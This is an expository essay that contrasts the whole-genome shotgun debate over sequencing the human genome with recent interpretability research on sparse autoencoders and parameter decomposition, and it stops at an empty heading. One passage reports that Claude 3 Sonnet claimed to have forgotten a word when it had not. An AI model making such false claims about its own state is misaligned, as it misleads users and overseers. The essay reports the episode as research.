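The committee had warned of millions of gaps, an estimate that is right for a genome read once or twice but far too high for one read ten times. It knew random sequencing took about ten readings of each stretch, compared with three for more orderly methods, but in 1988 even three were too expensive.

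The formula also assumes that the genome has no repeats. Suppose a chromosome has four unique stretches, numbered 1 to 4, separated by three copies of a 6,000-base repeat, R:

1 – R – 2 – R – 3 – R – 4

A 500-base read can run from stretch 1 into R, or from R into stretch 2, but it cannot cross R. The order 1 – R – 3 – R – 2 – R – 4 would produce the same reads, so no program can determine the right order from reads of this length, however many there are.

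Paired reads can solve this problem. The laboratory takes a fragment about 10,000 bases long and reads 500 bases at each end. The middle stays unread, but the laboratory knows that the two reads lie about 9,000 bases apart and point towards each other. If one read falls in stretch 1 and the other in stretch 2, then stretch 2 comes next. Contigs linked in this way form a scaffold, with a known order and approximate gap sizes. The method still fails when a repeat is longer than the fragment.

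### The exchange of 1997

In May 1997 the geneticist James Weber and the computer scientist Eugene Myers proposed sequencing the human genome this way, in *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing*. Laboratories around the world would read both ends of random fragments, many of them 5,000 to 20,000 bases long, until they had covered the genome ten times. One or a few computing groups would then assemble the reads into a genome sequence.

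Weber and Myers tested the idea with a simulation in which repeats made up a quarter of the genome and an overlap inside a repeat could not join two reads. At tenfold coverage the contigs averaged 226,000 bases. In each of 100 runs, a single scaffold spanned an imaginary chromosome of 400 million bases. About 16,000 gaps, averaging 70 bases, would remain in the genome.

They also expected to save money. At an optimistic 30 cents per finished base, sequencing clone by clone would cost $900 million by the end of 2003. Tenfold coverage would cost $300 million at 1 cent per raw base, plus $90 million for computing, although filling the gaps would cost extra. Biologists would have most of the sequence by about 2000. Because the DNA would come from several people, they would also get a large catalogue of human genetic differences.

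Weber and Myers still relied on maps. Biologists had already placed more than 30,000 landmarks on the genome, and Weber and Myers planned to build scaffolds from one landmark to the next. They wanted to skip the ordered clones, which they thought would take great effort to complete.

Phil Green of the University of Washington, who had written the assembly program PHRAP, replied in the same issue of *Genome Research* with *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* (1997). He pointed out that Weber and Myers had only simulated where reads would fall, without assembling any, and had assumed that a program would correctly join any reads that overlapped outside a repeat. Nobody had software that could do this with real data on that scale.

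Real repeats were also harder to assemble than the simulated ones. They cluster together, and some duplicated regions are hundreds of thousands of bases long, with copies more than 99.9 percent identical. When a laboratory sequences one clone at a time, the copies usually end up in different clones and cannot be confused. A whole-genome shotgun pools the reads from all the copies. Using DNA from several people would make the copies even harder to tell apart, because two slightly different reads could come from two copies of a repeat or from two people.

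Green estimated that mapping and preparing the clones took less than 10 percent of the budget, so skipping those steps would save little. Sequencing reads took 60 to 70 percent. Raising the coverage from about sevenfold to tenfold would increase that 70 percent to 100 percent, the cost of an entire clone-by-clone project. Combining Green's breakdown with Weber and Myers's price of 30 cents per finished base gives a cost of about 3 cents per raw base, three times what Weber and Myers had assumed. Much of the disagreement about cost was therefore about the price of a read, which was falling.

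Green's best argument was that a failure of the whole-genome shotgun would become apparent only late in the project. A laboratory that works clone by clone finishes each one quickly and can correct its methods before starting the next. In a whole-genome shotgun, laboratories would pay for nearly all the reads before attempting assembly, and if assembly then failed, "the entire project would have to be junked". He thought a pilot could not remove the risk, because the complications from repeats grow roughly with the square of their number. This was a good reason for public agencies to keep a method that worked, but less of an obstacle for a company willing to risk its investors' money.

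### Celera's attempt

Craig Venter, whose group had sequenced the first bacterial genomes by shotgun, founded Celera in 1998, and Myers joined the company. *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* says that Venter promised the human sequence within three years, four years before the public project expected to finish, and planned to sell access to databases built on it. The public project responded by prioritizing a rough draft.

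Both sides made testable forecasts. Venter predicted fewer than 5,000 contigs separated by tiny gaps, which is close to the Lander-Waterman figure for a genome without repeats. Maynard Olson predicted more than 100,000 separate pieces, too many to place on the chromosomes with the available landmarks.

Celera first tried whole-genome shotgun sequencing on the fruit fly. The method produced a good draft outside the densely packed regions, but only about 3 percent of the DNA being assembled was repeats, and Celera had almost 15-fold coverage. *The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001) reports that for the human genome, Celera ran 300 machines that produced a total of 175,000 reads a day. It stopped after nine months with 27 million reads, or 5.1-fold coverage, about half of what Weber and Myers had recommended. At that coverage, the formula predicts about 165,000 gaps even without repeats. Celera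 made up the shortfall with the public project's data, which were free to download.

Both groups published their drafts in February 2001. In *The Common Thread*, Sulston (2002) quotes the opening of Celera's article, which credited its sequence to "the whole-genome shotgun sequencing method". He and the other leaders of the public project did not accept this claim.

### How much Celera owed to the public data

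In March 2002 Waterston, Lander and Sulston argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had not tested whole-genome shotgun sequencing, because it had not published an assembly of its own reads alone. Celera had cut the public contigs into artificial 550-base reads, each overlapping the next by exactly half, and mixed them with its own reads. Unlike random reads, these artificial reads left no gaps, so a program could reassemble the public contigs from them.

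To show this, they cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way and ran the pieces through an assembly program. They measured the assembly by its N50, the length for which half of the sequence lies in contigs at least that long. The N50 was 421,000 bases for the evenly spaced pieces at twofold coverage, but only 11,000 for random reads, like Celera's own, at fivefold coverage.

They also objected to how Celera had placed its sequence on the chromosomes. Its whole-genome assembly consisted of nearly 119,000 scaffolds, and those longer than 30,000 bases covered only about 80 percent of the genome outside the densely packed regions. Celera used the public landmark maps to position the scaffolds. For its biological findings, it used a second assembly, which it built by first sorting reads into 3,845 groups based on the public project's clones.

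Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in April, in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They said they had started from 677,708 separate public contigs, most of them only 6,000 to 8,000 bases long, and had not used the order in which the public project had assembled them. They also said chromosome 22 was an unfair test because it is only about 1 percent of the genome, so most copies of each repeat are elsewhere, and because its sequence was finished, whereas most of the public data was rough. They repeated the experiment under increasingly realistic conditions.

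| Evenly spaced artificial reads from | Match required for an overlap | N50 of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 22 alone | 100 percent | 2,488,500 bases |
| Chromosome 22 alone | 94 percent | 256,000 bases |
| Chromosome 22, assembled with all the public data | 94 percent | 20,400 bases |
| All the public data | 94 percent | 6,800 bases |

The artificial reads therefore preserved a good deal of local sequence but could not have supplied order over millions of bases. Myers and colleagues credited this long-range order to their paired reads, which came from fragments of 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 bases. On average, each point in the genome lay inside about 39 of these fragments. Half of Celera's sequence was in scaffolds longer than 3.56 million bases, compared with 270,000 for the public draft. Celera's pairs also suggested that the public draft had an ordering mistake about every 70,000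 bases.

Waterston and colleagues were right that Celera had not shown what its method could do alone, and Myers and colleagues conceded that neither assembly was a pure application of it. But Myers and colleagues had good evidence that paired reads could order a mammalian genome over long distances, which Weber and Myers's critics had doubted most.

Celera had already run a fairer test in 2001, when it reassembled the human genome using only its own reads and short sequences from the ends of BACs, which act as widely spaced pairs. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison* (2004) compared the result with the nearly finished public sequence and found 97 percent agreement on order and orientation. The assembly used clones but did not need them to be ordered. It was a draft with many gaps, so it did not answer Green's objection that finishing a shotgun sequence would be expensive.

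### What later projects did

The public project soon adopted whole-genome shotgun sequencing too, using it at about sixfold coverage on the mouse genome, which is about as large as the human one. Waterston and colleagues reported that early assemblies had an N50 of more than 1 million bases for scaffolds but only 16,000 for contigs. The mouse team then matched the contigs to a BAC map to place the small ones, and used the BACs to finish the sequence. At the end of 2002, Powledge wrote in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* that the mouse draft was better than the first human draft and that whole-genome shotgun had become a conventional way to sequence genomes.

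Most of the mouse draft's advantage probably came from better software and paired reads. Even with ordered clones, the public project had a difficult assembly. In *Life, the Universe, and Everything*, David Haussler, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Gitschier that the human data arrived in pieces too small for finding genes and that two official attempts to assemble them were failing. Jim Kent, a graduate student, wrote a replacement program that had to reconcile 13 kinds of evidence, including the maps.

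Biologists could not close the remaining gaps in the human sequence until they could make much longer reads. In *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022), Nurk, Koren and colleagues, including Myers, used accurate reads of about 20,000 bases and less accurate ones of more than 100,000. A single 20,000-base read crosses the 6,000-base repeat in the example above and settles the order. The team published a gapless sequence of 3.055 billion bases, which covered every chromosome except Y and added nearly 200 million bases that earlier versions had missed or got wrong.

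They assembled the sequence from reads of the whole genome, without first putting clones in order. They also avoided one of Green's problems by choosing an unusual cell line whose two copies of each chromosome are almost identical. Nearly any difference between similar reads therefore had to come from a repeat or an error. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* notes that assembly is still necessary because no machine can read a human chromosome from end to end.

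### Which maps the project needed

Landmark maps were useful under either method. Weber and Myers planned to build on them, and Celera used them to place its scaffolds. Without a long-range map, a shotgun assembly in 2001 would have been a collection of sequences with no known position.

The case for ordered clones is more limited. Biologists did not need them to produce a useful draft by 2001, and Celera's later assembly suggests that biologists could have managed without them by paying for enough paired reads. But ordered clones made finishing much easier, because workers could repair one small region without interference from repeats elsewhere. They were probably necessary, given the short reads of the time, for a sequence as accurate as the one announced in 2003. Mapping was an inexpensive precaution if it really took less than a tenth of the budget.

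The committee's preference for clones was therefore reasonable in 1988, but it depended on the length and price of reads. Biologists first used paired reads for shotgun sequencing in 1990, and software that could assemble a mammalian genome came a decade later. The committee presented its conclusion as a fact about large genomes with many repeats, but it applied only to short reads and no longer held once long reads were available.

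Weber and Myers recall that Fred Blattner suggested a whole-genome shotgun for both *E. coli* and humans when biologists were first discussing the genome project, and that nobody took it up. A trial on *E. coli* would have shown little about humans, since bacteria have very few repeats. A fruit fly would have been a better test. But if each finished base took three readings, the committee's prices imply 33 to 67 cents per raw base. At that rate, tenfold coverage of just the fly's 120 million or so bases outside its densely packed regions would have cost $400 million to $800 million. Biologists could not afford a serious test of the committee's assumption until sequencing became much cheaper.

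## Listing a model's features with sparse autoencoders

Celera and the public project disagreed about methods, but they were trying to read the same sequence, so each could check its result against the other's. In 2024, teams at Anthropic and OpenAI set out to list the features of large language models without waiting for an agreed answer to check against. They took the sparse autoencoder, a method that had worked on very small models, and applied it to their commercial models.

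Listing all of a model's features with sparse autoencoders would be extremely expensive, and the list changes depending on how researchers produce it. Cheaper computing would help only with the expense.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation, the list of numbers at one point in a model, and rewrites it in two steps:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

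The first step, the encoder, turns the activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$, one for each entry in the dictionary. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the second step, the decoder multiplies each entry's arrow by its strength and adds the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{h}$. The arrows are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and together they form the dictionary. Training chooses all the weights and the constants $b$ to make this loss small:

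$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the entries, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix the length of every arrow at 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the arrows long.

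Suppose a model stores three features in two numbers, as arrows 120 degrees apart: $W_1 = (1, 0)$, $W_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $W_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has learned these arrows, and its encoder scores an activation by how far it points along each arrow. If only feature 2 is present, at strength 2, the activation is $(-1, 1.73)$. The scores are –1, 2 and –1, ReLU turns them into 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder returns the original activation exactly.

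Now suppose feature 1 is present at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1. The activation is (1.5, 0.87) and the scores are 1.5, 0 and –1.5. The encoder understates feature 1 and misses feature 2. The method therefore depends on few features being present at once.

The penalty also shrinks the strengths. In the first case, with $\lambda$ at 0.2, the exact answer of 2 has a loss of 0.40, all of it from the penalty. An answer of 1.9 has a loss of 0.39, so training pushes the strength below 2. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by replacing the penalty with TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

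### The dictionaries of 2024

Anthropic trained three dictionaries for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), using activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and the dictionaries' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations.

Many entries had a clear meaning. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When the team set this entry to ten times its highest normal strength, the model described itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that at least some entries correspond to something the model uses.

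In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million entries that they had trained on 40 billion tokens. Both teams had to deal with dead entries, which were never active across 10 million tokens.

| Model | Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Working entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.0 million | 2 percent | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.2 million | 35 percent | 2.7 million |
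| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | 65 percent | 12 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7 percent | 15 million |

OpenAI's dictionary had half as many entries as Anthropic's largest but more working ones, because the team had found ways to keep entries from dying. One was a second loss that trained dead entries to reconstruct what the others had missed.

Gao and colleagues measured how much the dictionary left out by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions. This made GPT-4's predictions only as good as those of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing. The same dictionary scores 98.2 percent on a more common measure, which compares using the reconstructions with setting every activation to zero. Setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor dictionary scores well by comparison.

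A larger dictionary would reduce the error, but probably not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error in their GPT-4 results, and one term in it does not shrink as the dictionary grows. With 32 entries active at a time, the formula gives an error of about 30 percent of the variation for a dictionary of 16 million entries, and about 20 percent for an infinitely large one. They suggest the remaining error could be noise, or structure that a sum of a few arrows cannot capture. If it is structure, no sparse autoencoder of this kind would find it, whatever its size.

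Since then, researchers outside these companies have worked mainly with smaller dictionaries that anyone can download. Barez and colleagues name Gemma Scope and its 2025 successor, Gemma Scope 2, as the main open collections for models with more than 10 billion weights. They report that dictionaries typically have 2 to 16 times as many entries as the activation has numbers, depending on the layer. For a model with 4,000 numbers per activation, that means 8,000 to 64,000 entries, hundreds of times fewer than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Many people can test the method with these collections, but they are far from a full list of a large model's features.

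### What a full list would cost

Anthropic's researchers tested how complete their largest dictionary was by checking whether it had features for things Claude 3 Sonnet clearly knew. The model could name every London borough, but they found features for only about 60 percent of them.

The missing concepts tended to be rare. The team checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had entries, and compared the results with how often each word appeared in the training text. A dictionary was more likely than not to contain a concept if the concept's frequency was above roughly one in *N*, where *N* is the number of working entries. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working entries to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

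The team thought it was probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the single layer it had studied. It expected that listing every feature in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing than training the model had. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that a full map of a leading model may need billions or trillions of features. That is roughly 60 to 60,000 times as many as OpenAI's dictionary had.

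The computing needed to train a sparse autoencoder would rise faster than the number of features. It is proportional to the number of dictionary entries multiplied by the amount of training data. The Anthropic team reasoned that if each entry needs a certain number of examples of its concept, the data must grow in proportion to the dictionary. A dictionary 100 times larger would then need 10,000 times the computing. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, with data rising as roughly the 0.65 power of dictionary size, which gives about 2,000 times the computing. They expect this pattern to stop holding at some point, because there would be less and less data per entry.

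Either way, each feature would become 20 to 100 times more expensive. The price of a base fell as biologists scaled up sequencing, but the feature list is more like the physical map. The National Research Council committee expected the map's last clones to be by far the most expensive.

Researchers also have to label the features. They usually show a language model passages on which a feature is active, ask it for a description, and test how well the description predicts where else the feature is active. A description that is too broad can easily score well. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "all instances of *stop*" scored well. Catching such mistakes requires checking passages where the feature should be inactive. They found this extremely expensive with GPT-4, so they used a cheaper program that could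 describe only simple patterns of words.

All these estimates assume that every concept needs its own entry, which may be wrong. A model could represent New York City by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged this possibility, and said that "all the features" might be the wrong way to think about the goal. The length of a full list, and so its cost, depends on which combinations get their own entries.

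### Different dictionaries for the same model

Leask and colleagues tested whether a larger dictionary is just a more complete version of a smaller one. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer of GPT-2, a small public language model, and moved entries between them. If adding an entry from a larger dictionary reduces a smaller one's error, the entry contains information the smaller one lacked. If the error rises, that information was already in the smaller dictionary and is now counted twice.

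Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 22 percent higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was 13 percent higher. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, as Anthropic's results on rare concepts suggest it would be.

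Many of the other entries in large dictionaries were combinations, like the one for "Einstein". To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, on the arrows of a 49,152-entry dictionary. It described each arrow using about four entries. For example, it broke the arrow for the Android operating system down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of an arrow's parts, a language model picked the right arrow from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the arrows, so this breakdown was also incomplete.

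Training produces entries like "blue square" because they lower the penalty. In the example with three arrows, suppose features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, which makes the activation (0.5, 0.87). Describing it with two entries gives a penalty of 0.40. If training adds a fourth entry that points at (0.5, 0.87), the penalty falls to 0.20, although the model still has only three features. A larger dictionary has more room for such entries.

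The list also depends on chance, because training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much this matters. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries each on the same layer of a small model, Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall.

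An entry counted as shared if its encoder and decoder arrows both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its partner's, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This is quite close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random arrows are usually almost at right angles. Only 42 percent of the entries were shared. After nine runs, about 35 percent of the entries in a typical dictionary had not appeared in any other run. In a dictionary of 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two runs shared only 30 percent.

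Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Earlier studies had found that more than 90 percent of entries recurred in GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older type of autoencoder, which is trained with a penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this type is more stable than TopK, which the OpenAI team had adopted because it gave better reconstructions.

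Many of the unshared entries have poor labels, but some have very good ones, so they can't all be dismissed as meaningless. For example, one run produced an entry for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and the most similar entry in the other run was active on fragments of longer words.

A clear label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues in which dictionaries for untrained models with random weights also received plausible labels.

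The genome project could catch errors by having a second centre sequence the same DNA, because any difference between the two results meant that at least one was wrong. But two dictionaries can differ in most of their entries and still reconstruct the activations equally well, so we can't use the loss to determine which is right. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have an entry for every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstructions using one entry at a time and explain nothing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that a dictionary can function well without having reproducible features.

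### Entries that miss cases, and a simpler rival

Even an entry with the right label can be unreliable. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but training penalizes using two entries more than using one. Training can avoid the extra penalty by adding some of the "starts with S" direction to the direction for "short" and leaving the general entry inactive on that word, even though it still works on most S words. Researchers call this feature absorption.

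*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in the Gemma Scope dictionaries, using the first letters of words because the right answers are easy to check. It found more absorption in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active entries. This is a problem for completing the list by scaling up, because a larger dictionary covers more rare concepts but also tends to have more combined entries, more absorption and less agreement between runs.

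Researchers detect absorption by comparing an entry with a linear probe, a single arrow that they fit to labelled examples, such as activations from words that do and do not start with S. A probe takes much less compute to train than a dictionary, and it may also work better. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a comparison of detectors for harmful intent in users' requests, which it tested on kinds of request that were missing from the training examples. Probes on the raw activations did very well even on these. Detectors that used a sparse autoencoder's entries did worse, and retraining the autoencoder on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

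This may be because a detector built on dictionary entries cannot use anything the dictionary left out. The result makes it less likely that a general list is also the best tool for finding particular concepts. Barez and colleagues now recommend probes and similar methods when researchers already know which concept they want to find.

But a probe can only detect a concept that somebody has thought to look for, while a list of features can reveal others. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it said that it had. The features active just before the reply included one for inner conflict. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. They said they might not have thought to look for inner conflict in advance. The best remaining argument for listing features is that it can lead to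 discoveries of this kind, which the DeepMind comparison did not test.

### Replies and repairs

Some researchers who found these faults still defend the method for limited uses. Paulo and Belrose see a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. This advice is sensible for someone exploring a model, but following it means giving up on a complete list of the model's true parts.

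Gerasimov and colleagues offer a stronger defence. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, an entry had a match in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries. Most entries reappeared either in nearly all of the dictionaries or in almost none, and the first group was larger. The 75 percent is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent, because the two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder arrows to match.

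Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some of the stable entries and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often. Removing the stable entries did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. The unstable entries were also more likely to track superficial things. Their descriptions mentioned fragments of words 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the stable entries.

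This reduces the worry about disagreement between runs but does not remove it. The experiment measured average effects, and an entry for something rare but important would also have a small average effect. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in a larger model with a larger dictionary.

The unstable arrows differed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of the space of activations. This region had fewer dimensions than the one the stable arrows occupied. Gerasimov and colleagues think that different runs often describe it with different sets of arrows, much as two surveyors might lay differently angled grids over the same field. If so, the region is real but its division into particular arrows is arbitrary, and researchers should list the whole region as one part. A standard sparse autoencoder cannot do that, because it divides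 everything into single arrows.

To get a more consistent dictionary, they also pooled the entries from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new dictionary that started from these. The result was more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. Further training made some of its entries less stable again, which suggests that the unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. The method also takes more compute than training a single dictionary, because it requires several training runs.

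Other groups have changed the training itself. Gerasimov and colleagues describe versions that tie each arrow to patterns in the data, order the entries so that the first few already give a rough reconstruction, or train on text the model has written. All of these improve agreement between runs, but agreement is not enough to show that the entries are the model's real parts, because a method can repeat the same mistake every time.

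A more drastic repair is to change the language model itself. Dictionary methods can reliably recover the original arrows when those arrows are nearly at right angles, but the features of a large language model probably don't meet this condition. Barez and colleagues describe recent work in which Miller and colleagues train the language model and the autoencoder together while pushing the dictionary's arrows towards right angles. Each activation then has a single description in terms of the dictionary, which researchers can recover reliably. But these descriptions apply to the altered model, and researchers would still have to show that its features match those of the original.

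## Better ways to take networks apart, and trials on small models

Interpretability researchers have no common plan like the one from 1988, but they too have been improving their methods and testing them in small trials. They have developed alternatives to the sparse autoencoder and tried most of them on small models, some so small that the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

A sparse autoencoder describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the weights compute it. Most of the alternatives are meant to explain the computation.

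### Splitting the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing up a network's weights, an approach called parameter decomposition. A neuron-by-neuron description of a network is already perfectly accurate, but it is needlessly long. Braun and colleagues wanted parts that meet three requirements:

- Together, the parts add up to the original weights.
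- The network needs only a few of them for any one input.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $P_c$ one part, $f(x;\theta)$ the output for input $x$, and $S(x)$ the set of parts needed for that input. The requirements are then

$$\sum_c P_c = \theta, \qquad f\Big(x;\sum_{c\in S(x)}P_c\Big)\approx f(x;\theta), \qquad \sum_{c\in S(x)}\sum_l \text{rank}(P_{c,l})\ \text{small}$$

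with $S(x)$ itself as small as possible. The rank of a part in layer $l$ measures its complexity. A part of rank one reads the activation along a single arrow and writes its result along another.

Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. Those weights could form one part. Deleting that part should change the output when the network uses the fact and not otherwise.

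The pentagon network from *Toy Models of Superposition* makes a good test. Its weights form a table with two rows and five columns, and each column is one feature's arrow. When only one feature is present, the network needs only that feature's column, so the five columns are the right parts to split it into.

Braun and colleagues judged which parts of a network mattered for each input by using gradients, which estimate how the output responds to a tiny change in each weight. They kept the highest-scoring parts and trained them to reproduce the network's output. This attribution-based method was impractical for large models because each part took as much memory as the whole network. Researchers also had to guess how many parts an input would need, and gradients often poorly predict what happens when a part is removed completely.

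Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, built the parts from rank-one pieces, each within a single weight matrix, which take far less memory. They also replaced the gradients with small networks that predict each piece's importance for the current input, from 0 to 1. To test the predictions, they weakened the pieces at random. A piece with importance $g$ runs at strength

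$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always runs at full strength, while one with importance 0 can run at any strength, including none. Training penalizes high importance, but it also penalizes changes in the network's output. A piece should therefore score low only if the network can do without it.

### Networks with known parts

Both teams tested their methods on toy networks.

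| Network | Attribution-based method | Stochastic method |
|---|---|---|
| Five features stored in two numbers | Found all five arrows, about 10 percent too short | Found all five, with lengths within about 1 percent |
| The same, with an added step that copies the two numbers | Failed | Found the five arrows and two pieces for the copying step |
| 100 simple functions computed by 50 neurons | Split both weight matrices into 100 parts | Split the first matrix into 100 parts and kept the second as one block |
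| 102 functions computed by 51 neurons in three layers | Struggled with more than two layers | Succeeded |

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey allowed 20 pieces in the pentagon network, but training used five and left the other 15 close to zero. Sparse autoencoders tend to keep dividing a simple operation more finely when they have room to. The copying step tested whether this method would do the same, and it did not.

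In one case, though, the researchers did not know in advance whether the second matrix of the 50-neuron network was one block or 100 parts. They preferred the newer method's answer because it reproduced the network's computation more cleanly and fitted their theory better. That is reasonable, but it means they partly used the method to decide the answer they were testing it against.

### A small language model

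Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, moved on to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They split all 24 matrices inside the layers, which hold 28 million weights, but not the table that converts between words and activations, which holds the rest.

The team found that random weakening was too lenient a test. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the score for a word and another subtracts 3. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, but deleting only one shifts it by 3. With thousands of pieces, random trials can easily miss the most damaging combinations, so they added a procedure that searches for them during training.

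This also rules out decompositions that are just lookup tables and explain nothing. Such a decomposition would give every training input its own part, which reproduces the right output for that input and is unnecessary for all others. It would fail as soon as somebody switched on a few of the supposedly unnecessary parts, because they would interfere with the output.

The team allowed 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 were in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 for each token. The number in use hardly changed when the team varied the number allowed from half to four times the original. This is good evidence that the count depends on the network rather than on a setting the researchers chose. Sparse autoencoders have no such natural limit on the number in use.

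The pieces reproduced the model's predictions with varying success. The last column of the table below shows what share of its original training the model needed to predict as well as the pieces did.

| Pieces in use | Prediction error | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 percent |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82 percent |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27 percent |
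| Necessary pieces only | 2.94 | 12 percent |

The decomposition did worse in the search for damaging combinations. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions, the difference from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps, so removing certain combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces severely disrupts the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring a perfect score would be too strict, because a long enough search could add up many tiny, harmless effects until they changed the output, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

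Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as training the model itself. It took more than a quarter of the computing, because each batch required running the model several times.

When the team announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on the Alignment Forum, it called the method "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. One reader worried that the method relies on pieces that matter for only a few tokens, whereas the mechanism behind something like deception might be active on many. The method did find two pieces that direct attention to recent words across several attention heads, each active on more than 96 percent of tokens. But the training penalizes frequent use, so the worry is still reasonable.

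### Larger models, with fewer requirements

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried parameter decomposition on larger models. They tied each piece of a weight matrix to a feature in the activations that switches the piece on or off. They also trained the pieces to reproduce that matrix's output instead of the whole model's final prediction. They split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small, but only one matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion weights, is the largest model in this line of work so far, and the matrix they split contains about 0.2 percent of the model's weights.

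To measure how coherent the pieces were, they gave a language model four passages on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

| Decomposition method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 68 percent | 62 percent | 57 percent |
| Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) | 37 percent | 20 percent | 22 percent |

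On the two larger models, the older method's pieces were no more coherent than chance, or only slightly more. This is a poor sign for a method described as nearly ready, although its inventors say it needs a lot of tuning for each new model and might have done better if they had run it themselves.

Cao and colleagues got better scores partly by dropping the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and that the model keep working when any combination of unnecessary pieces is removed. When they tested these requirements, the effects on their scores were mixed or negative. But the scores mostly measure whether a piece has a recognisable meaning, not whether the network computes with it. They also fixed the number of pieces in advance, at 442,368 for GPT-2 small, so that number doesn't measure how many parts the model has.

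Cao and colleagues did find some evidence that the model uses the pieces. Researchers already knew which attention heads in GPT-2 small help complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Cao and colleagues found pieces that matched the known steps, and deleting one pair suppressed the attention pattern that steers the model away from the repeated name. Other pieces were coarser than expected, such as one for words that follow any name rather than a particular name.

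### Transcoders and attribution graphs

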